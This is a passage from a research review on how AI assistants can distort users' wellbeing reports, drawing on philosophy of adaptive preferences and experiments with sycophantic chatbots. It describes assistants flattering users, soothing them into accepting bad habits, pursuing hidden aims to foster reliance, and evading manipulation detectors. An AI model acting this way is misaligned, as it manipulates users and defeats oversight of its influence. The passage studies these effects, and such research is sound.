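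Sumner doesn't accept every contented judgement, and *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) examines the two conditions he sets. The information requirement deals with cases like the businessman who dies content, unaware that his wife was unfaithful, his children only wanted the car and his partner was embezzling from the firm. For Sumner, a person is well enough informed if no new information would change her evaluation of her life. The autonomy requirement deals with people such as the "hopeless beggar" and the "dominated housewife", who may know the facts. Sumner suspects that indoctrination or exploitation has lowered their standards and that they never had the chance to form values of their own.

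For Sumner, then, the question about Helen is whether she knows enough and whether her standards are her own. A researcher could partly check whether she knows enough by telling her something true that the assistant had left out and asking her again. Checking her autonomy is harder, because six weeks of friendly reassurance falls somewhere between indoctrination and unaided reflection, and Petersen points out that Sumner never says which account of autonomy he has in mind.

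Petersen also asks what happens when two informed judgements conflict. Suppose Helen learns in June that the man was seeing someone else all spring, and decides April was a bad time after all. Two years later, with different values but the same knowledge, she decides it was good for her. Sumner's theory doesn't determine which judgement counts, so a developer who chooses the date of the survey may also be choosing the result.

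Another of Petersen's cases casts doubt on the information requirement itself. A stranger points a gun at you, counts to ten and walks away, and you never learn that the gun was a toy. Because a false belief caused your terror, those moments can't count as bad for you under Sumner's theory. Petersen finds this hard to believe, and most readers probably will too. If terror based on a mistake counts, some comfort surely counts as well, even when the assistant's account was wrong.

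Hawkins doubts that the autonomy requirement works, citing characters from two novels. Celie, in Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, has a husband who beats her and tells her for years that she is stupid. She wants the beatings to stop, but she rates her life higher than a reader would because she expects so little for someone like herself. She leaves him only after two strong-willed women show her that other lives are possible. Quoyle, in Annie Proulx's *The Shipping News*, grows up unloved and then adores a wife who steals from him and sleeps with other men. Hawkins argues that Sumner traces the problem to the social origins of people's values and overlooks its psychological roots. She suspects that no theory can correct for such cases while leaving the final judgment to the individual. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, also objects that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme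 form of subjectivism.

### Adapting to what one can get

Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about cases like these as examples of adaptive preferences, which are preferences that adjust to the options a person has. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objects mainly to how such preferences form, because the fox changes his mind without realizing why, unlike someone who deliberately trains himself to want less. Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country won't change her mind just because a city flat becomes available, whereas the fox may want the grapes again once he can reach them. In Helen's case, one could ask whether she would keep her new standards if she met a man who replied the same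 day.

Amartya Sen was more concerned with how adaptation distorts measurement. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), he argued that people in lasting hardship learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so measuring their satisfaction understates their deprivation. He preferred to look at what people are able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), listed central capabilities, including bodily health and affiliation with others, that she argued governments should secure even for people who have learned not to want them. On this approach, a survey of Helen's satisfaction matters much less than whether she has friends to turn to and could leave the man if she chose.

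Donald Bruckner disagreed in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), arguing that many of these preferences are rational and worth pursuing. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has adapted to her options, but it would be odd to call her enjoyment a mistake. Bruckner distinguishes good adaptations from bad ones by how the person herself appraises them.

The runner's case also differs from Helen's because the runner's knee won't mend. She loses little by giving up a wish that can't come true. Helen could leave the man, but being content with less makes her less likely to. Celie, too, could always have left. An assistant that soothes people may therefore do the most harm when their circumstances could improve, and a survey that measures only satisfaction won't distinguish those users from users who are coming to terms with a loss.

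### Endorsement on reflection

Bruckner's test relies on the judgment of the person whom the assistant has influenced. It is appealing because an outsider needs a good reason to overrule Helen if she looks back on how her standards changed and approves. But the influence can produce the approval that is meant to justify it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's developer has trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health and supports her bad habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified by it at the start.

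Kanwal and Tran's requirement that people endorse the outcome at the end has the same weakness. They suggest one could ask over a longer period instead of on a single date, which would catch regrets that are slow to surface but not a change that lasts.

Language models could worsen this circularity by leading the reflection themselves. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses them to help people work out and express their values for AI systems. The paper cites research in which prompting people to consider trade-offs produced more stable statements of what they wanted. This is a sensible way to help someone with half-formed views, but the questioner can still shape a stable answer. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe users' preferences and perceptions as evolving through mutual influence in lasting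 relationships with AI, which makes it even harder to find a version of Helen who can judge from outside that influence.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at how a preference changed to decide whether the change is real. If a person's later answers are better formed than her earlier ones, an AI system should follow them, but it may be right to ignore other changes. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the change happened, which a survey score doesn't show.

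A developer could avoid this circularity by asking for Helen's approval in advance. In March she might say that she would like to worry less but doesn't want anyone to talk her into putting up with more. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express such preferences about being influenced, and suggest adding one. But some people, like Celie, would set their own limits far too low.

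### Agreement between the old self and the new

Carroll and colleagues' rule of unambiguous desirability requires that every possible self rate the result at least as highly as inaction. This avoids having to choose between Alice's standards at the start and her standards at the end. The help with Maya's sleep would probably pass. Helen's new contentment would fail, because by her March standards six more weeks of waiting are worse than having no assistant.

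The test also rules out help that many people would want to keep. Before therapy, the perfectionist may regard lower standards as slackness, so her earlier self would reject the treatment. When doing nothing is the only option that passes, as in Bob's case, Carroll and colleagues suggest that the developer should ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule makes alignment trivial, since in real life it would often recommend doing nothing.

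This rule may work better for reading surveys than for guiding assistants. A developer could count a gain as established only if the user's old and new standards both support it, and treat other gains as open questions. That would confirm Maya's improvement without declaring the perfectionist's therapy worthless. But the developer would need a record of each user's earlier standards, which a score of 5 out of 10 doesn't provide.

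### Limits on how far a person changes

Kanwal and Tran propose two caps on change, without judging whether the change is good. They describe one as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits only how far a person may be from the baseline at any moment.

The other cap applies to the sum of these distances, which keeps growing for as long as a change lasts. If the cap on each month's distance were 0.5 and the cap on the sum were 3, a steady shift of 0.4 would stay within the monthly cap but exceed the cap on the sum in the eighth month, even if the shift were a lasting recovery from self-loathing. And because the formula compares expected preferences, it could show no influence from an assistant equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes.

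Limits of this kind make sense as a precaution, since a large error does more damage than a small one. But they are little help in judging whether Helen is better off, because the size of a change doesn't show whether it is good for her. Celie's transformation was enormous, while a small lie at the right moment may hardly change a person's preferences.

Kanwal and Tran also propose a limit on inner conflict, meaning disagreement between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. In their example, a parent whose long working hours undermine the family they are meant to support should change the goal to fit the commitment. But several of the measures they suggest are symmetrical, so they would record the same drop in conflict if the parent came to care less about the family. Helen's assistant could make her more coherent by persuading her that she never much wanted to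 marry.

### Comparison with human deliberation

One can also judge an influence by comparing it with a process people already trust. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) does this for political opinions. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. People can accept this as a fair way to change opinions without agreeing on which direction opinions should move.

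Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting and chatbot behaviour. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after.

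About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On average, the models moved opinion in a similar way to the deliberative polls, and the association was statistically significant for both the political and the AI questions. The travel group showed no such association, so the content of the discussion mattered, not just talking to a chatbot.

However, the chatbot conversations didn't narrow the spread of opinion as the polls had. Deliberation reduced the standard deviation of participants' answers by about 0.13 points. After the chatbot conversations it rose by about 0.1, although this rise wasn't significantly different from the change in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear more than fellow citizens with opposing views do, but they didn't test this. An assistant can pass a test of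 average influence while moving individuals in ways that deliberation would not.

Participants' opinions of the conversations were a poor guide to how much the conversations had influenced them. They rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the other models, yet all six models changed participants' views by about the same amount.

Hewitt and colleagues present the benchmark as one signal among others and don't recommend training models to match it. An assistant might reach the same conclusions as a deliberative poll by worse means, or reach different ones because it gave better information.

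A similar test for wellbeing could assign some people to an assistant and others to a well-run discussion group, then compare how the two groups' standards changed. Helen's assistant would look worse if the discussion group made people like her less willing to wait. But a deliberative poll relies on balanced briefings and competing experts, and nobody can write a balanced briefing on whether Helen's man is really busy. Hewitt and colleagues could also compare changes across 65 proposals, whereas a life satisfaction survey has a single question. An assistant and a discussion group might produce the same average rise on that question for different reasons.

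## Short experiments and user ratings: what assistants change in people's view of themselves

A wellbeing survey alone cannot show whether an assistant has distorted people's answers, because nobody can check how satisfied someone really is with their life. Researchers can instead ask about something a short conversation cannot have changed, such as a person's character, or something they can check, such as a test score. If the answers change but the thing itself does not, they have isolated the assistant's effect on how people describe themselves.

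### Personality ratings after nine minutes

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, asked 92 people in the United States to rate themselves on 20 personality traits, using sliders from 0 to 100. Each participant then chatted with GPT-4o for five to fifteen minutes (nine on average) and rated themselves again. The researchers randomly gave half of them personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the other half impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet.

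The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself 100 times on each of the 20 traits and took the averages. They then added up the differences between each participant's self-ratings and GPT-4o's averages. Someone who rates herself 40 on a trait where GPT-4o averages 70 is 30 points away, and if she rates herself 50 after the chat, she has moved 10 points closer.

Participants' ratings moved closer to the chatbot's after personal conversations. Ratings moved more in longer conversations, but participants chose when to stop, so the people most open to the chatbot may have stayed longer.

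Nine minutes of chat doesn't change anyone's character, so the change must have been in how people described themselves. Participants' descriptions moved towards the profile of the same chatbot and became more alike, which would be unlikely if talking about their hopes had only prompted reflection and made the second set of ratings more accurate. The evidence is weaker because each group had only 46 people, and because Li and colleagues chose traits that earlier research suggested would shift in short interactions.

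An assistant can also change how people see themselves while talking about something else. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by the psychologist Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments, mostly about politics, with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the first in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In that experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, another with a version instructed to affirm their views, and a third with a version instructed to question their views. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

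Across the experiments, flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. People who talked to a flattering chatbot were also more inclined to think themselves better than average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. A chat about gun control doesn't make anyone more intelligent or empathetic, so their view of themselves changed without any change in the traits. Helen's assistant went further and gave her an account of her life in which she is more patient than most people.

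The third experiment compared flattering chatbots that supplied facts on the user's side with ones that only validated the user. The one-sided facts accounted for the effect on certainty and extremity, and the validation for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Training an assistant to stop complimenting users might therefore make it less pleasant without making it much less influential.

### Who was right in the quarrel

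Conflicts between people are closer to the subject of a wellbeing survey, since most such surveys ask about relationships. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

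They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or critical chatbot over eight turns. Afterwards, they rated on 7-point scales how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise mend things.

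| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" (flattering minus critical) | Willingness to make amends (flattering minus critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use. Some of each effect may come from the comparison chatbot's criticism making people doubt themselves, rather than from flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval.

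Participants' messages to the other person were consistent with their ratings. Three quarters of those in the critical groups apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those in the flattering groups.

A conversation like this could raise a wellbeing score through one route and lower it through the other. Someone who leaves a chat convinced that she was right may think better of herself that evening, which could raise her answer through the reporting route. If she never apologises and the friendship cools, her life gets worse, and her answer may fall through the wellbeing route. A survey taken after the chat but before the friendship cooled would record only the rise.

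### Why agreement is persuasive

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) concludes that even an ideal reasoner can become more confident without getting any closer to the truth when she consults a chatbot that tends to agree with her.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Helen thinks it 60% likely that the man is just busy, and that she trusts her assistant as she would a friend who is right about such things 70% of the time. When the assistant agrees with her, she should move to 78%. If it agrees again the next evening and she treats this as new evidence, she should move to 89%. But if the assistant would have agreed with whatever she suggested, its agreement is not evidence and she should still be at 60%. Her only mistake is assuming that its replies depended on whether she was right.

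Flattering advice doesn't always have this result, though. The website Human Progress quotes the abstract of an experiment in which an AI advised 1,500 participants on 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered them and disproportionately raised points in favour of what they were already inclined to do. On average, the advice still moved people away from their initial leanings, though most of the experts surveyed had predicted otherwise. Perhaps people had thought only of points on their own side, so even a few on the other side were new to them. Rathje's flattering chatbots, by contrast, had instructions to validate the user, and an ordinary assistant may be less one-sided.

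An assistant can also change people's beliefs without flattering them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read a single AI reply about each, and rated them again. Detailed replies in a moderately confident tone moved beliefs most. Very confident replies also changed how strongly people held a belief, but reversed fewer opinions. In surprisingly many cases, participants ended up opposed to the AI's position, often because they had misread it.

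Wu and colleagues measure changes in the strength of a belief separately from changes of mind. This distinction matters for wellbeing surveys because a 0-to-10 question registers small changes in strength. Helen could still believe that her life is going reasonably well but answer a point higher because she has fewer doubts.

### Self-assessments that researchers can check

Logic problems have right answers, so they allow a stricter test. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people work through 20 problems from the Law School Admission Test with the help of AI. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the published version covers two experiments with about 500 participants, half of whom worked without AI. After each task, participants judged how well they had done, and the researchers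 promised extra pay for accurate judgments.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that people using AI scored about 3 points higher but overestimated their scores by about 4 points, and that the gap between self-assessment and performance widened. The promise of extra pay makes boasting unlikely, so these people were probably sincerely wrong, as an honest respondent to a wellbeing survey might be. A developer who compared how well people with and without AI thought they had done would have detected a real benefit but overstated its size.

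People can also misjudge how much they use AI and what they gain from it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants did four simple tasks and chose each time whether to use AI. They used it more often than people had predicted they would, and the researchers found no evidence that it saved time or effort. A survey that asked users whether an assistant had made their lives easier could record the same misjudgment.

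People can continue to misjudge their ability after they stop using an assistant. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse in a later exam without it and did not recognise the decline. It also notes that learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with support that they won't have in the test. Fernandes's participants judged work that an assistant had helped them produce, and these students judged their ability from practice that an assistant had helped them with. Someone who discusses her relationships with an assistant every evening is in a similar position when she judges those relationships, because the assistant has helped shape them.

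### Whether anyone notices

A polling firm probably can't correct for an assistant's influence by asking respondents about it, because the experiments give little reason to expect people to know when they have been influenced. Rathje's participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng's participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", and those who thought their adviser more objective were influenced more.

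In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, some participants believed that a person had written the reply and others believed that an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted the writer less and rated the reply lower, but the reply changed their judgement of themselves by about as much. A survey firm therefore could not estimate an assistant's influence on respondents by asking how much they trust it.

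Automated monitoring of the conversations does not solve the problem either. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some groups the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as making the user rely on it, or benign, such as encouraging independence. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten turns. For loneliness, the belief was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support.

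The researchers then ran existing tools for detecting manipulation or persuasion on the transcripts. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with how far beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which would account for about 2% of the variation. The tools may be good at spotting manipulative language, but a developer couldn't use them to discard the affected conversations and trust the remaining users' survey answers.

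Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the change directly, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. According to the abstract, models underestimate how much people change, but the detailed results are mixed: GPT-4o predicted too little change, while models from Google and Meta predicted too much. Participants' ratings rose by only 3.3 points on average, but the standard deviation was about 22, so the small average hides large changes in a minority of people, as it can when a model targets only its most gullible users.

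### Minutes and months

Participants in most of these experiments answered questions within minutes of the conversation. An effect of one point on a 7-point scale might be gone by the next morning, in which case a survey three weeks later would miss it. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But those conversations worked by giving people counterarguments, and people may retain a good argument for longer than a flattering impression of themselves.

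Hardly any of the experiments included a wellbeing scale, which is usually found in trials lasting weeks. A person can become more certain about gun control without becoming more or less satisfied with her life. The results on self-ratings and quarrels are more relevant to wellbeing, because people judge their lives partly by how they see themselves and their relationships. Even so, nobody can convert a one-point rise in feeling "in the right" into a change in life satisfaction.

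### How users rate conversations that mislead them

Conversations from ordinary use aren't controlled experiments, but they include people talking to an assistant about things that matter to them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI model to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users, meaning ones that could give them false beliefs, lead them to judgements that don't reflect their values, or lead them to act against those values.

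The potential for severe distortion was rare, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements, and one in 6,000 for actions. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of disempowerment potential, at about 9.5%. The beliefs at risk were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, like Helen's belief about the man. Most of the users involved sought validation and then built on it, and few tested the assistant's claims against reality.

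The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted distorted value judgements. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying "it wasn't me".

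Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, some of which contained signs that the user had already acted. Those signs often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings partly follow from how the researchers identified the cases. The study also didn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so it doesn't show that users changed their minds once they saw the consequences, a change that would be good news for delayed surveys. The people who leave ratings may not be typical users.

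The drop in ratings did not extend to users who had adopted false beliefs, whose conversations still received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Anthropic's summary of the research describes people who appeared to have acted on such beliefs and still rated the conversations favourably. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, with consequences that included financial losses and isolation, but most continued to hold the beliefs.

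A developer who trained directly on these thumbs-up ratings would reward some of the conversations that mislead people. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer, has the same bias. They generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and kept the reply that the model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, did not share the users' bias, but did not correct it either.

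A delayed survey that asks about regret, as Anderson and colleagues propose, should detect bad advice that visibly backfires better than it detects false beliefs. A woman who loses a friend over a message the assistant recommended has a reason to reconsider the advice. A false belief may never give her such a reason, because she can explain away the trouble it causes. If the assistant has persuaded her that her family is plotting against her, she may see the estrangement as an escape and report no regret. Her answers about what has happened in her life, such as whether she still sees her family, depend less on that belief than her answer about how satisfied she is.

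## Trials lasting weeks: what standard wellbeing questionnaires recorded

Several longer trials included wellbeing scales, which most of the short experiments did not. Researchers wrote and scheduled the questionnaires, much as an outside polling firm would. If a few weeks of talking to an assistant readily inflated people's answers, these trials had a fair chance of detecting it. For the most part, wellbeing scores changed little, but there were clear changes in what people believed about the assistant and wanted from it.

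### A chatbot with a friendliness dial

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of repeated conversations, in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied how strongly its behaviour encouraged a relationship. The friendliest version joked, simulated emotion, claimed life experiences and confided more as the weeks passed, while the least friendly was cold and formal.

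Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one distant reply to the same message, and used them to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding the vector to the model's numbers at one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. The researchers set the strength by first multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Each participant got one of these five settings, and 0 left the model unchanged.

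The researchers steered the chatbot to be friendly or cold rather than instructing it, because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while steered models barely moved. But steering towards friendliness also made the model flatter people more. Over a slightly wider range of settings, its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%.

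Before and after the four weeks, participants filled in the WHO-5 and short scales of depression and anxiety, loneliness, and contact with friends and family. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. They also asked about the chatbot, mostly with sliders from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Friendly minus cold versions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
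| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 points | 11.7 to 17.3 |
| Believing that AI is conscious | +4.9 points | not given here |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | 3.2 to 8.5 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because their units differ. If the slider answers had a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented but plausible figure), the shift towards "friend" would be about 0.6 SD and the shift in beliefs about consciousness about 0.2 SD. Both would be far outside the interval for emotional health.

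That interval is narrow. On a 0-to-10 question with a standard deviation of 2 points, 0.05 SD is 0.1 points. A trial this precise would probably have detected a lead like assistant Q's, which was 0.2 points.

The shifts in belief and desire needed repeated use. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had one session with the same chatbot and answered again about a month later. Friendliness had no significant effect on whether they thought AI was conscious or whether they wanted its companionship. In the four-week trial, the friendly versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session but only 4 points more at the twentieth. Attachment to the friendly versions still grew, and participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose faster with them than with the cold ones.

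Friendly versions also slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, by about 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. A developer who measured mood at the end of each chat would have preferred the friendly versions, even though the results on the scales at the end of the month did not favor them.

What people talked about affected their scores slightly. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to debate UK policy. After four weeks, emotional health was 0.06 SD lower in the first group than in the second. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had better emotional health and the group that discussed personal topics had about the same. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations may not have harmed people directly, but may have kept them from a benefit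 they could have had from other conversations. This comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

### The optional goodbye

Sliders are self-reports too, so Kirk and colleagues added a behavioral check. At the very end, they told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money.

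About 44% said goodbye. Their earlier ratings of sadness about the conversations ending averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for those who left immediately, so the ratings evidently reflected more than politeness.

The goodbyes are less useful for judging the effect of friendliness. Moderately friendly versions got the most, but the coldest version also got many. Overall, the friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness. At the coldest setting, about 16% of those who said goodbye felt more negative towards the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, though this again compares two separately recruited studies. Goodbyes are evidence of attachment, but they can't confirm that the chatbot left people's wellbeing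 unchanged.

### One conversation, two or three weeks later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial closer to the delayed survey that developers have in mind. In it, 2,302 people in the UK each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and answered questions again two to three weeks later. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the ninth, a comparison group, chatted about hobbies.

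About 75% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did about 60% of the hobby group, because the chatbot gave tips there too. The researchers combined about ten questionnaires on mood, symptoms and wellbeing into a single score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04). The share of people whose depression or anxiety scores had crossed the threshold for clinical concern was similar in every group, at roughly 6% to 8%.

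Participants who said they had followed the advice reported more improvement than those who said they hadn't. The hobby group showed the same pattern, if anything more strongly, so the difference may not show that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues offer several explanations. Following tips of any kind may be good for people, or people who are ready to change their lives may both follow advice and feel better. People who tend to report following advice may also tend to report feeling better, perhaps because they think the study expects it. A developer who compared users who took an assistant's advice with users who ignored it could therefore mistake a difference in how people answer questionnaires for an effect of the assistant.

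In half of the advice groups, the chatbot could see participants' personal details and their earlier questionnaire answers, which an independent survey channel would withhold. Participants in those groups were slightly more likely to report following the advice (78% against 74%), and their wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 higher than in the other advice groups, though no higher than in the hobby group. The trial can't show whether the questionnaire answers made any difference, because the chatbot received them together with the personal details.

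### Assigned use and chosen use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people and a chatbot exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

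But people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever version they had. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. The researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

The same difficulty affects a much longer study of people who use AI for company. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively, for companionship or to share personal matters, tended to keep doing so. Those with higher use at the second survey had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the association.

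This fits the idea that companions crowd out friends. The design leaves the cause open for several reasons:

- Nobody assigned the use. Someone whose friends had moved away might turn to a chatbot and become unhappy, and the chatbot need not have caused either the isolation or the unhappiness.
- The second survey measured later use, time with other people and wellbeing all at once, so it can't show which changed first. The first survey did not measure time with other people at all.
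- Once Zhang and colleagues had accounted for wellbeing at the start and use at the end, use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later.
- About 63% of participants did not return, mostly because they were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had found them. Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they can't adjust for differences they didn't measure.

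Still, a year is far longer than any of the trials, and a four-week experiment could miss slow effects. Randomly assigning people to an AI companion for a year would be hard to justify.

### Comparisons with no assistant

Kirk, Luettgau and Fang all compared one kind of chatbot conversation with another. If every version had raised questionnaire scores by 0.2 SD, the difference between versions would have been zero. To detect an effect that all assistants share, researchers need a group that doesn't use an assistant.

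In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Four surveys included a 20-item loneliness scale and an 18-item scale of social health. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on either measure or on people's relationships.

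With only about 90 people per group, the typical chance difference between the two averages is about 0.15 SD before adjusting for participants' earlier scores, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 SD. Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants directly how much the chatbot had helped or harmed their relationships. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported a bigger impact. Their reports may have been accurate, or seeing the chatbot as humanlike may have made its influence seem larger. The loneliness scores don't help decide between these explanations, because they showed no overall change.

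People who have never used a chatbot are now hard to find, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of giving up AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 services. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, which also reported seeing more people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing.

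If ChatGPT had inflated its users' answers, their scores should have dropped when they stopped using it, unless the influence lasted longer than two weeks. Broader wellbeing did not drop, and loneliness fell. If loneliness fell because participants saw more people, their wellbeing itself changed, not only their answers. But participants knew what they had given up and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group had dropped out by the end, which could bias the comparison. The researchers also planned the sample to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, so a difference of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.03 is not strong evidence.

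*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes one trial that did raise scores on standard scales, run over a semester at several universities. Students with the AI reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.23 SD at week 4 and 0.33 SD at week 6. Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among those with the AI. These effects show that wellbeing questionnaire scores can change within weeks, so the null results in other trials don't simply reflect insensitive scales. It is harder to say whether the students felt better or had learned to describe their feelings more favourably, since a student who gets an AI for mental health probably expects it to help.

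### Lower satisfaction with the same social life

The clearest sign of the reporting route in these trials is a fall in satisfaction. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants discussed personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship, in 12 sessions with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. A fourth group had no AI.

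The three versions did not differ in their effect on how good or bad people felt in general. But participants who used the flattering version were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of about 0.20 SD). They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group.

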